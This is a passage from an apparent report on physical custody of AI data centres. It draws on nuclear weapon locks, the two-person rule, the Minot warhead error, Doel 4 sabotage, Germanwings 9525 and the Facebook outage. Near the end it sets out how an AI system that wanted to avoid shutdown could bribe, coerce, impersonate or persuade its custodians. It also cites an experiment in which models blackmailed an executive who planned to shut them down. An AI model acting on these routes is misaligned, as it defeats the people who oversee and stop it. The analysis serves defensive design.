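These measurements are more useful if custodians set physical rules in advance. They might require that certain racks draw only standby power overnight, that a particular server never has a network cable, or that outgoing traffic stays below a fixed volume. A person with a meter can check each rule without trusting any software in the room, and can also confirm that a machine has stopped after someone orders it off. The rules would not catch a model that pursued its own aims during working hours, on its assigned machines and within its usual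 traffic, because to someone beside the rack it would look the same as a model doing its job.

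## American guards and coded locks on nuclear weapons in Europe

Unlike the staff at Natanz, who could not tell that anything was wrong, American soldiers guarding nuclear weapons at allied air bases in Europe around 1960 could see the weapons and anyone who approached them. But a lone sentry probably could not have stopped a pilot from taking off with a bomb. The United States responded by putting coded locks on the weapons, so the case allows a direct comparison between human guards and a technical barrier built into the weapon.

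### How custody became a formality

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, but American planners wanted allied air forces to be able to use them within minutes of a Soviet attack. Officials got around this conflict by promising that the weapons would stay in American "custody", a word that does not appear in the Act. NATO's military headquarters took "custody" to mean that an unauthorised person could get at a weapon only by force, but did not specify how much force.

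Civilian custody had already weakened inside the American government. In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, posted its own custodians at military bases to look after the most powerful bombs. The military chiefs complained that this made their forces less ready. By 1957 the commission had agreed to let military officers act as its custodians at those bases, which left the military responsible for checking itself.

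In January 1960 NATO's commander in Europe decided to put allied strike aircraft on alert with complete American bombs on board. Two years earlier, Defense Department officials had assured Congress that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the aircraft. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, went to Europe in November and December 1960 to see for themselves. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them.

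In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew recalled finding groups of four allied aircraft that could leave at five minutes' notice. The only American guard was a soldier of 18 or 19 with a rifle. Agnew asked him whether he would shoot if the four pilots climbed into their planes, and came away thinking the arrangement was ridiculous. According to *Harold M. Agnew*, a memoir by fellow weapons physicist Garwin (2015), the sentry was supposed to fire on any aircraft that tried to take off with an American warhead.

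Agnew was speaking 45 years after the event and regarded the lock as his own invention, so he had a personal stake in the story. But the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, had described the same weakness at a closed session (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962). He said that the United States had in practice turned the weapons over to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons.

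The sentry would have noticed the pilots and could have reached their aircraft, but he would have struggled to decide what to do. In a real war the same pilots would have run to the same planes, so he would have had a few minutes to judge whether the alert was genuine before shooting an ally. He might not have been able to ask anyone. Holifield's group found that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

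*NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, a memorandum to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, reports that a Pentagon task force considered the safeguards against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure adequate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also saw no need for change. Pender, a State Department lawyer, was less comfortable with the chiefs' position. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020) quotes his impression that units in the field would use the weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president.

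### A lock that needed a code from elsewhere

Agnew proposed an electronic lock inside each weapon. Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had called for something similar in 1958, although Garwin says that Agnew learned of their report only in 2012. Agnew built a demonstration model with Donald Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory. When they rehearsed, the red and green lights came on the wrong way round, so Agnew changed his commentary to match. The demonstration convinced the committee members, although Agnew later admitted that the device did not work.

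The finished device became known as a permissive action link. It contained a switch that kept the weapon's arming circuit open until someone entered the correct code. With early versions, two people connected a decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code, of which each knew only half. Later versions let the aircrew enter the code from the cockpit. Garwin writes that too many wrong attempts locked the weapon permanently, and the manufacturer then had to rebuild it. A thief allowed five tries at a four-digit code would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing it, and later six-digit codes reduced this to 1 in 200,000.

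On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to buying coded locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the analysis by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that persuaded him. Wiesner distinguished four purposes a lock might serve.

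| Purpose | Wiesner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Stop one mentally ill person from using a weapon | Existing measures already did this in part, and a lock would probably settle the matter |
| Satisfy the law and politics of American control | Outside his technical review |
| Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle | A lock would certainly deter it |
| Make a weapon useless to a group or state that had seized it | Not fully possible until a weapon could destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock |

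Captors with enough time and skill might therefore have defeated the early locks. Later designers wanted locks that were harder to bypass. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) quotes one who thought bypassing a lock should be as hard as removing someone's tonsils "from the wrong end".

Wiesner put the cost of the programme at about $23 million, with installation finished by August 1964. Garwin, who worked on the plan, later calculated a cost of $140 million, at $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons. Even the higher figure was small compared with the cost of the weapons and the forces that carried them.

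The protection depended on who held the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders at any level could hold it, and that in an emergency they could release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. That would make the weapon as ready for use as under the old arrangement, but it would also bring back the old weakness, because anyone who could overpower or persuade the custodian might get both the weapon and the code.

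### Two people who can check each other

A lock cannot protect against someone who has the code and is allowed to be there. The American military's main safeguard against such a person is the two-person rule. Accounts of its origin usually trace it to the same 1958 RAND study. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

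This requirement of equal knowledge provides most of the protection. If a technician opens a weapon while a guard with no technical training looks on, the guard cannot judge what the technician is doing. The technician could make a dangerous change and explain it as routine. A second technician would recognize the change as dangerous, and the first, knowing this, would be less likely to try it.

Both people also have to pass reliability screening, which matters because two people who conspire can defeat the rule. Supervisors and medical staff look for signs of instability, drug or alcohol problems and poor judgement, both before and after they approve someone. A commander can remove a person from nuclear duties at any time. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973) includes the Defense Department's directive on protecting the weapons and data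 on the screening programme.

Split codes build the same principle into the equipment. A custodian who trusts a colleague may let them work alone for a few minutes, but if each of them knows only two digits of a four-digit code, neither can unlock the weapon alone.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes the central problem of nuclear command as the "always/never dilemma", in which a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and nobody must be able to use it otherwise. Feaver (2017) warned in testimony to the US Senate that any fix to the system may have unintended effects that become clear only after thorough exercises.

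Agnew recalled that when the locks were proposed, the military complained that he did not trust them and that the code might not arrive. He replied that they were not supposed to act without it. His reply addressed unauthorised use, but not the case of a commander who had a genuine order and no code to unlock the bomb. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the second objection more carefully to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He said that communications would be fragile in a nuclear war and that American forces might be left with useless weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters.

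Holifield shared some of this concern. His committee had pushed for locks on weapons at allied bases, but he objected to putting them on American ships, where foreign troops could not reach the weapons and a lock might only cause delay.

Safeguards make a weapon less likely to be usable when a genuine order comes. Suppose that each of two custodians has a 99% chance of being present and doing their part, and that the code has a 95% chance of arriving. The weapon will then be usable about 93% of the time (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.931), compared with 99% for a single custodian and no lock. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the difference that worried Lemnitzer. A sick custodian disables one weapon, whereas a destroyed headquarters could disable every weapon that depends on it for a code, so an enemy would have good reason to attack the headquarters first.

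Preventing unauthorised use and keeping the force dependable do not always conflict. Agnew remembered one Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, who liked the lock because it would let him spread his weapons over more bases without worrying that somebody would use them. Without it, he had to keep them locked away in a few places. Dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy, so the lock would also have made his force more dependable.

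Commanders can also resolve the dilemma in favour of readiness by giving authority to people closer to the weapons. Arceneaux argues that states that do this early in a crisis endanger strategic stability. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, concludes that political leaders have asked the American commands to do the impossible.

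### Six warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The people who loaded and flew the aircraft thought its cruise missiles had no warheads. The New Atlantis (2008) reports that the warheads' absence went unnoticed for more than a day, and the usual estimate is about 36 hours.

The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), written by advisers to the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a change of plan. The bomber was due to carry 12 missiles on two racks, and staff at Minot had swapped one of the scheduled racks for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used daily, so the crews collected a rack from the old list whose missiles still had their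 warheads.

Four groups should have caught the error: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew. None carried out the required check. A missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead, so a glance at the rack would not have revealed the error. The towing crew at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads.

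The board found that the checks at Minot had been wearing away for years:

- The first check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work until it was finished. To save time, crews had begun connecting the trailer while it was still under way.
- Staff had once surrounded racks of missiles without warheads with orange cones and placards. By 2007 they were using a single sheet of paper, and the board could find no written instruction on what the marking should be.
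- Crews no longer checked serial numbers and signed a form each time they handed over a bomber's weapons, although crews handling warheads for land-based missiles still did.
- Some staff did not think that an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

Inspectors had missed all this. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the review, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Some inspections required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

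The board also blamed declining attention to nuclear work since the end of the Cold War. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on it. In several headquarters, the most senior person working with nuclear weapons daily was now a colonel rather than a general. This explanation is plausible, but it is harder to test than the findings about cones and signatures, and nuclear advocates had reason to favour it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised a later task force on the incident for drifting from fixing problems into promoting the nuclear mission.

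Adding more checks of the same kind would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, because the four groups did not check independently. They apparently shared the belief that the missiles were empty, and each could assume that an earlier group had looked. Four independent groups that each caught nine errors in ten would together have missed only one in 10,000. The two-person rule has the same weakness, because a colleague who shares the mistake behind a wrong act can't recognise the act as wrong. The board's recommendations included storing live warheads separately from missiles without them and bringing back signed handovers with serial numbers, which force each group to compare the object in front of it with a record.

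### What people and locks each supplied

The coded lock kept the weapon's arming circuit open whether or not anyone noticed an intruder, was willing to shoot or could reach headquarters. It also kept working after an aircraft had carried the weapon away from its guard. Of the six questions, those about noticing, willingness and time became much less important, because the weapon stayed unusable until somebody unlocked it and its safety no longer depended on a guard acting in time.

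People had to check where the weapons were and what condition they were in. A coded lock could have made the warheads from Minot harder to misuse, but it would not have revealed that they were hanging under a bomber's wing, which the crew at Barksdale discovered by looking. People would also have had to recover any stolen weapon, since Wiesner expected that thieves might eventually get past the lock.

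Arming a bomb required both a code held by a distant commander and a person at the weapon or in the cockpit to enter it. This is especially relevant to remote takeover because an intruder who broke into the communications system and stole the code would still have needed someone there to enter it.

This arrangement suits nuclear weapons because they are almost always switched off. An AI data centre runs day and night, so a manual lock is practical only for rarer acts, such as copying model weights out of storage or restarting machines after an emergency. Feaver's dilemma is reversed for shutdowns, since custodians must always be able to stop the machines when there is good reason, and nobody should be able to stop them otherwise. A coded lock on the power switch would prevent some malicious or mistaken shutdowns, but an intruder who blocked the code could also keep a custodian from shutting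 down a hijacked machine.

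## Sabotage by trusted staff at Doel 4 and on Germanwings flight 9525

The American rules for nuclear weapons assume that any guard or technician may be a threat. Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor near Antwerp, had less strict rules for its turbine area in August 2014, when someone with permission to be there drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine. Less than eight months later, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

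### An open valve at Doel 4

The turbine drives the plant's generator and stands outside the nuclear part of the site. On 5 August someone opened a drain valve on its oil system. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. Jan Bens, the head of the country's nuclear regulator, told MPs that the alarm worked. But the drain was so large, he said, that a great deal of oil had already gone when it sounded (summarised in Dierick, 2015, *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales*, a report to the Belgian parliament). The reactor shut down automatically, but too late to save the turbine, whose shaft seized.

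The saboteur had also turned the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed", according to the Belgian public broadcaster BRF. A technician who glanced at it would have seen nothing wrong. A person standing at the equipment could therefore mislead the staff without the sophisticated software that was needed at Natanz.

The valve at Doel 4 worked by hand, which protected it from network intruders but not from anyone who could walk up to it. Adding more manual controls gives a malicious employee more means of sabotage.

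Repairing the 1,700-tonne turbine in Germany cost about €30 million, Business Recorder reported when the reactor returned to service after four and a half months. BRF puts the combined cost of the repair and the outage at almost €140 million, so most of the loss came from the reactor standing idle. The outage came when Belgium already had two other reactors out of service because of flaws in their pressure vessels and was worried about its winter electricity supply.

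Prosecutors were sure that the culprit was an insider who "must be an employee or a subcontractor" of the operator (Galindo, *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor*). That did not narrow the search enough. One MP said about 60 people had access to the area. The plant had not properly tailored its badges to individual employees, and it had too few cameras. In November 2019 the police published a composite portrait of a white man in dark clothes and glasses. Investigators closed the case in 2022 without publicly identifying a culprit.

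The motive is unknown too. The head of Belgium's threat-analysis body said investigators were concentrating on terrorism, but Bens understood this to be one of several possibilities, including a grudge against management. In a 2024 book, the energy specialist Alex Polfliet points to two earlier attempts to sabotage pumps at the plant, and to two workers who had left for Syria in 2012. No public evidence connects those workers to the valve, and nobody claimed responsibility.

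### What the regulator changed

Bens told MPs that the prosecutors wanted to convict someone, while he wanted to make sure that nobody could do the same thing again. He imposed a "four-eyes" rule, under which staff had to work in pairs, and required more cameras and a new badge system. Fewer people could enter the area, and some of those who had worked there moved to other parts of the plant. World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward* reports that the regulator also demanded extra checks that safety equipment and emergency systems were correctly set up. The measures applied at both Belgian nuclear power stations, and some applied at other nuclear sites.

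Cameras and individual badges might have deterred the saboteur and would have made him easier to find, but they would not have stopped the oil from draining once he had opened the valve. A colleague standing next to him could have stopped him or raised the alarm while there was still oil in the tank. A routine check of the valve might also have worked, if the inspector tested the valve and did not rely on the sign.

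Bens said that the plant had already used double checks for some sensitive operations, and that extending them to every operation exposed more staff to radiation. He expected to review which tasks needed a second person. The same question will arise in a server hall. The drawback there is mostly the added expense, and a manager looking for savings may decide that one person is enough.

MPs also argued about restarting the reactor while the saboteur might still be on the staff. Jean-Marc Nollet, a Green MP, thought the plant could not be fully safe until the police had found him. Bens replied that other people might also be capable of sabotage, so the protection had to work whoever the culprit was. Bens was right that an arrest would have left the weakness in place, but Nollet's concern was also reasonable, because an unidentified saboteur who kept his job could have studied the new measures.

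The operator suspended some guards from the security company G4S but took them back after a few days because their work was unconnected to the incident. The regulator was careful about removing people, and Bens warned that stigmatising staff without good reason could backfire. The Brussels Times' *Doel 4 nuclear reactor officially reconnected to Belgium's electricity grid* (2025) reports that the reactor returned to the grid in October 2025 for another ten years.

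### Why organisations trust the people they know

The sabotage fits a pattern that Bunn and Sagan had just described in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They found that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Because nuclear operators rarely share their own failures, the guide draws on cases from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units.

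Their first warning is against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Her protectors then strengthened her security against outside attackers. Some officials suggested keeping Sikh bodyguards on the outer perimeter, but she refused because this would contradict her claim to be secular. On 31 October two of her Sikh guards, one of them a long-serving favourite, killed her.

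Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for political reasons. This is sound when the warning is about a specific guard, but harder to accept when it covers a whole religious group, most of whose members were presumably loyal. A rule that no guard of any religion could be armed and alone with Indira Gandhi would have been fairer, but it would not have been enough, because her two killers acted together.

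Adding guards may not help either. In one database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards were responsible for 41%. That does not prove that guards are less honest than other employees, because the figure does not account for their share of the staff or their greater access. But it is a reason for custody plans to treat custodians as a possible threat as well as a safeguard.

Background checks are the usual safeguard against insiders, but Bunn and Sagan argue that managers trust them too much. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in Podolsk where he had been a trusted employee for many years. A check at hiring cannot detect a decision someone makes long afterwards. Bens reached the same conclusion about Doel, where the authorities vetted staff every five years and could miss anyone who became a threat between checks.

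Colleagues are better placed to notice a change, but they often keep quiet. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and told some fellow union members that if a holy war came, they should look out. None of them seems to have reported it. Yemen later arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders in critical infrastructure, 97% of the culprits had worried a supervisor or co-worker beforehand. But the study started from people who had committed sabotage, so it cannot be used to estimate how many harmless employees had also worried somebody.

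Insiders learn how the defences work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether he was under investigation. The Doel saboteur evidently knew which valve to open and which sign to turn, and may have known which areas had no cameras. Custodians of an AI system would likewise know the inspection times, the alarm thresholds and which colleagues skip steps.

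Managers also tend to assume that staff follow the rules. At Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, the guard company told its officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target. The guards performed very well, and the company collected $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences there and hammered on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium. The protesters set off several alarms, but a new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking. The cameras that would have let them check from their desks had been broken for months.

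### A door that kept the captain out

After hijackers seized four American airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors against intruders. The designers also had to provide a way in if the pilots collapsed. On the Airbus A320, a crew member outside can request entry on a keypad or enter an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay if nobody inside reacts. Because a hijacker might force the code out of a flight attendant, a pilot inside can block entry with a switch. The designers thus gave final control of the door to whoever is in the cockpit, on the assumption that this person is trustworthy.

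On 24 March 2015 that assumption failed on a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. According to the 2016 final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the captain left the cockpit at about 10:30. Within half a minute the co-pilot had changed the altitude selected on the autopilot from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the aircraft began to descend steadily towards the French Alps.

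The captain asked to be let in about four minutes after leaving. He used the keypad and the intercom, knocked, and called out to the co-pilot. Air traffic controllers repeatedly tried to reach the aircraft by radio. Near the end, the cockpit recorder picked up what sounded like violent blows on the door. The door held, and the aircraft hit the mountainside at 10:41, about six and a half minutes after the captain's first request.

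The captain nearly passed the six tests for a custodian. He noticed something was wrong, he had the authority and the will to act, and the danger was confined to one aircraft. He probably had enough time, since a pilot in the other seat could have levelled off in seconds. But he could not get through the cockpit door to reach the controls, and more warning would not have helped without a way in.

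On the outbound flight that morning, the co-pilot had rehearsed by briefly selecting an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nobody noticed, because controllers had already cleared the aircraft to descend and its path looked normal.

Screening had missed him too. He had suffered a severe depressive episode during his training, and the authorities had let him fly on the condition that his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. He saw several doctors in the months before the crash. Two weeks before it, one diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Neither he nor the doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. The BEA thought he probably feared losing his right to fly and the income that went with it. It also found that German rules were unclear about when a danger to the public outweighed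 a patient's right to confidentiality.

The BEA recommended clearer rules on confidentiality, support groups run by fellow pilots, and ways to reduce the financial loss to pilots who lose their medical certificate. It did not recommend weakening the cockpit door. That was reasonable, because if the captain could always open the door from outside, an attacker could force the captain to do so. An AI company that locks its server racks faces the same decision. A custodian who can hold the lock shut from inside has sole control of the room, but a lock with an outside override is only as safe as the people and systems that can use the override.

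### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot needed the toilet, a flight attendant would go in and stay until the pilot came back. American airlines already did this, and many European ones quickly followed.

The attendant might only need to open the door for the locked-out pilot, and did not have to fly the aircraft or overpower anyone. Having a witness there might also discourage someone who was still undecided. An attendant could also help if the remaining pilot fell ill. In July 2015 an EASA task force supported keeping the measure and proposed reviewing it after a year.

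Pilots' unions and some airlines disliked the two-person cockpit rule. A determined pilot might be able to stop a flight attendant from reaching the door switch, and close to the ground could crash the aircraft before anyone reacted. Having a flight attendant take the place of a pilot who left the cockpit kept the door open longer and made its opening more predictable, which could help a hijacker waiting in the cabin. The rule also gave many more people access to the cockpit, some of them less thoroughly vetted than the pilots. In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks, taking account of matters such as psychological screening and support for pilots. In April 2017 the Lufthansa group, which owned Germanwings, announced that its airlines would drop the requirement, having concluded that it did not make flying safer and created security risks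 of its own.

Neither side could prove its case from experience, because murder by a lone pilot is so rare that a year or two without one is almost no evidence of whether a rule works. The rule can also fail simply because people don't follow it. In November 2013, the captain of a Mozambican airliner was alone in the cockpit when he flew it into the ground in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. The airline's procedures already required a second person in the cockpit, and the Namibian investigators listed the failure to follow them as a contributing factor.

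### How much protection a second person gives

The airlines' objection about access applies to any site with custodians. A second person can check the first, but is also one more person who might turn malicious. The arithmetic below shows which effect is larger, using illustrative figures because nobody has measured how often custodians of AI hardware turn malicious.

Suppose that each custodian has a 0.1% chance of turning malicious in a given year. With 25 custodians working alone, the chance that at least one turns is 1 − 0.999^25, or about 2.5%. If the site hires 25 more so that everyone has a partner, the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. Over ten years, the chance with 50 custodians is about 39%. A large custody programme will therefore probably employ a malicious person eventually.

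Pairing helps when neither person can do the damage alone. If the members of a fixed pair turn independently, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The chance that this happens in at least one of 25 pairs is about 0.0025%, roughly 2,000 times lower than the 4.9% chance that somebody on the staff has turned.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because two people who share a shift may also share a grievance, a lender or a political cause, and one can try to recruit the other. If the partner of a custodian who has turned has a one-in-ten chance of having turned too, the chance that both have turned is 0.001 × 0.1 for each pair, or about 0.25% for at least one of 25 pairs. That is a hundred times the figure under independence, but still well below 4.9%.

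| Arrangement of 50 custodians | What the damage requires | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each can act alone | One person turns | 4.9% |
| 25 fixed pairs, acting independently | Both members of a pair turn | 0.0025% |
| Staff can choose their partners | Any two of the 50 turn and find each other | 0.12% |
| 25 fixed pairs, partner turns one time in ten | Both members of a pair turn | 0.25% |

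In the last figure, the 0.1% includes people recruited by others. If it covers only people who turn on their own, and each has a one-in-ten chance of recruiting an honest partner, the result doubles to about 0.5%, because either member of the pair can be the recruiter.

The third row is a reason not to let custodians arrange their own shifts. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs, so two malicious custodians who can find each other and swap duties are far more likely to end up together than they would be if pairs were fixed. A supervisor who assigns partners at random and at short notice removes most of that advantage. Random assignment also gives a malicious custodian less time to recruit any one colleague, although partners who barely know each other may be slower to notice odd behavior.

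There is little evidence on how often insiders conspire. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies involving several insiders. That number resembles the one-in-ten figure used here but measures something different. It may also understate the danger at a site with a two-person rule, because a thief who can steal alone has no reason to look for a partner. In 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet when Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell surveyed nuclear-security experts from most of the countries that hold such material, none rated groups of insiders as a highly credible threat.

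### Reaching a custodian who is honest

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that malice arises by chance. But an outside attacker can choose a custodian and try to influence them, even one who had no wish to harm anyone.

Bribery is the obvious way to turn a trusted employee, and it works best on someone who is in debt or feels badly treated. Money can also tempt people whom nobody has bribed, as it apparently did Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets. Employers have some influence over whether staff feel badly treated. In the study of computer sabotage, 92% of the cases followed a bad event at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Bunn and Sagan add that fair complaint procedures and action against bullying managers are neither difficult nor expensive.

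Coercion can defeat a two-person rule. In December 2004 thieves stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves went to the managers' homes disguised as policemen, held their families hostage and made both men cooperate. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Neither man had to recruit the other, because the thieves threatened both at the same time, so an estimate that treats partners as independent cannot account for such an attack.

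The police uniforms were a form of impersonation, which can now be done by video. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million after a video call with computer-generated fakes of senior colleagues. A custodian who takes instructions by phone or video can be deceived in the same way, and someone who believes an order is genuine will carry it out without feeling that they are doing anything wrong.

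Persuasion may be the hardest route to guard against because the custodian can come to believe they are doing good. Bunn and Sagan mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to its poor security. He seems to have expected a reward. Screening for disloyalty or terrorist links would not have found him.

An AI system that wanted to stay in control of its hardware would have good reasons to try these methods. The more controls are hardwired, the more it needs a person to operate them. It also needs people to keep the power and cooling running and to replace failed parts. Winning over the custodians would preserve this help, whereas attacking the building would not. The system would only need a goal that a shutdown would frustrate to reason this way, not hatred of anyone.

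Such a system would also have some advantages over a human manipulator. It could talk to every custodian at once, for months, and adjust its approach to each one. If it could read the company's email, it might find out who was ill, angry or short of money. It could imitate a manager's voice and pay custodians with stolen funds.

Experiments provide some evidence that models will take this route. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers control of a fictional company's email, then let them discover that an executive who planned to shut them down was having an affair. Many of them threatened to expose him. The scenario was artificial and left the models few other options, so it shows that they could resort to blackmail but not how often they would in real use. The evidence on persuasion is much older and weaker. In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in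 two typed conversations, each with a person who had been certain they could refuse to release it. Both agreed to release it, but he never published the conversations, so outsiders can't judge why.

An attacker who can approach many people needs only a low rate of success. If each custodian has a 2% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. But anyone who refuses may report the approach. Suppose the attacker approaches custodians one at a time and has to stop once someone reports it. The attacker then succeeds before being exposed only about 4% of the time if half of those who refuse make a report (0.02 ÷ 0.51), and about 29% of the time if only one in 20 does (0.02 ÷ 0.069).

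To produce that difference, custodians would have to feel safe reporting an approach, even an embarrassing one that they had taken seriously for a while. They would hardly have to be more honest. The Germanwings co-pilot concealed his illness when disclosure could have ended his career, and Mobley's colleagues had little to gain from speaking up. If a company punishes a custodian for having listened to a manipulator, the next custodian will probably keep quiet.

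To avoid a shutdown, an AI system may only need to persuade a custodian to wait, and a two-person rule can make this easier. Suppose each of two custodians on duty has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's influence, independently of the other. If both must agree before they cut the power, the attacker can block the shutdown about 2% of the time. If either can act alone, the attacker has to influence both, and the chance falls to 0.01%.

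It therefore makes sense to let one person stop the machines, even if restarting them or copying model weights requires two. But a single malicious or mistaken custodian could then cause an outage, as one person apparently did at Doel. Whether an AI company would accept that risk depends on how much an hour of lost computing costs and how quickly it could restart safely.

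## Data centres with and without staff: the Facebook outage and Project Natick

On 4 October 2021 a maintenance mistake disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet and from one another. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about six hours, and engineers had to go to the data centres in person to get them running again. But anyone who can enter a server hall can also break something there, on purpose or by accident, so operators have good reasons to keep people away from their machines.

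### How one command disconnected Facebook

A private network called the backbone connects Facebook's data centres through tens of thousands of miles of optical fibre. Engineers often take part of it offline for repairs. According to Facebook (2021), a command meant to check the backbone's spare capacity instead took down every connection in it. Facebook had a tool to catch dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

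An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses computers use. If one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws its own address from the internet's routing system. This makes sense when one site's connection is faulty, but the whole backbone was down, so all the servers withdrew their addresses at once. The rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, although the servers still worked.

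No intruder was involved in the outage. The engineers' usual access to the data centres depended on the network that had failed, and many of their diagnostic tools depended on the address system, which was also unavailable. Their out-of-band network, meant for emergencies, was down too. Facebook did not explain why, but it was evidently not separate enough from the main network.

### Locks that slowed the rescuers

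Sending engineers to the data centres worked, but it took time. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook makes its routers and servers difficult to modify even for someone standing next to them. Engineers had to follow special access procedures before they could confirm the fault and restore the backbone. Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, passed on a report that staff badges had stopped working, though Facebook did not mention this in its account.

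Large data centres normally have guards and technicians on site at all hours. If Facebook's had them during the outage, they apparently lacked the skill or permission to repair the routers, since the company had to send others. A technician who is allowed to replace disks but not to touch the network equipment cannot serve as a custodian of the network.

Facebook concluded that better security on every other day justified the delay. That is reasonable for an accident. The outage cost the company money and inconvenienced billions of people, but the fault did not spread while engineers were getting into the building. In a takeover, an intruder could use those hours to copy model weights or move to another site.

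If the doors are easier to open in an emergency, an attacker could cause an outage and then send an impostor to repair it. A site can reduce this danger by giving custodians only the power to disconnect machines. Facebook's engineers needed deep access to complicated equipment because they had to debug and restart it, but disconnecting a machine requires much less access. An impostor with the same limited access could cause an outage but could not easily install malicious software.

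In the last stage of the recovery, Facebook had to restore traffic gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Staff knew how to bring the load back safely from drills in which Facebook took a whole data centre or region offline, although it had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone.

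Facebook's engineers had an easy case, judged by the six questions. They noticed the problem at once, they had the will and the authority to fix it, and nothing was spreading. They still needed hours to reach the equipment. They also relied on software to repair it, which was safe only because nobody was interfering with the software.

### Repairing computers one at a time

Facebook needed a few skilled people at a limited number of sites, but a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, in July 2024 required someone at almost every affected desk and server. The update reached Windows computers automatically and crashed them, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number affected at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

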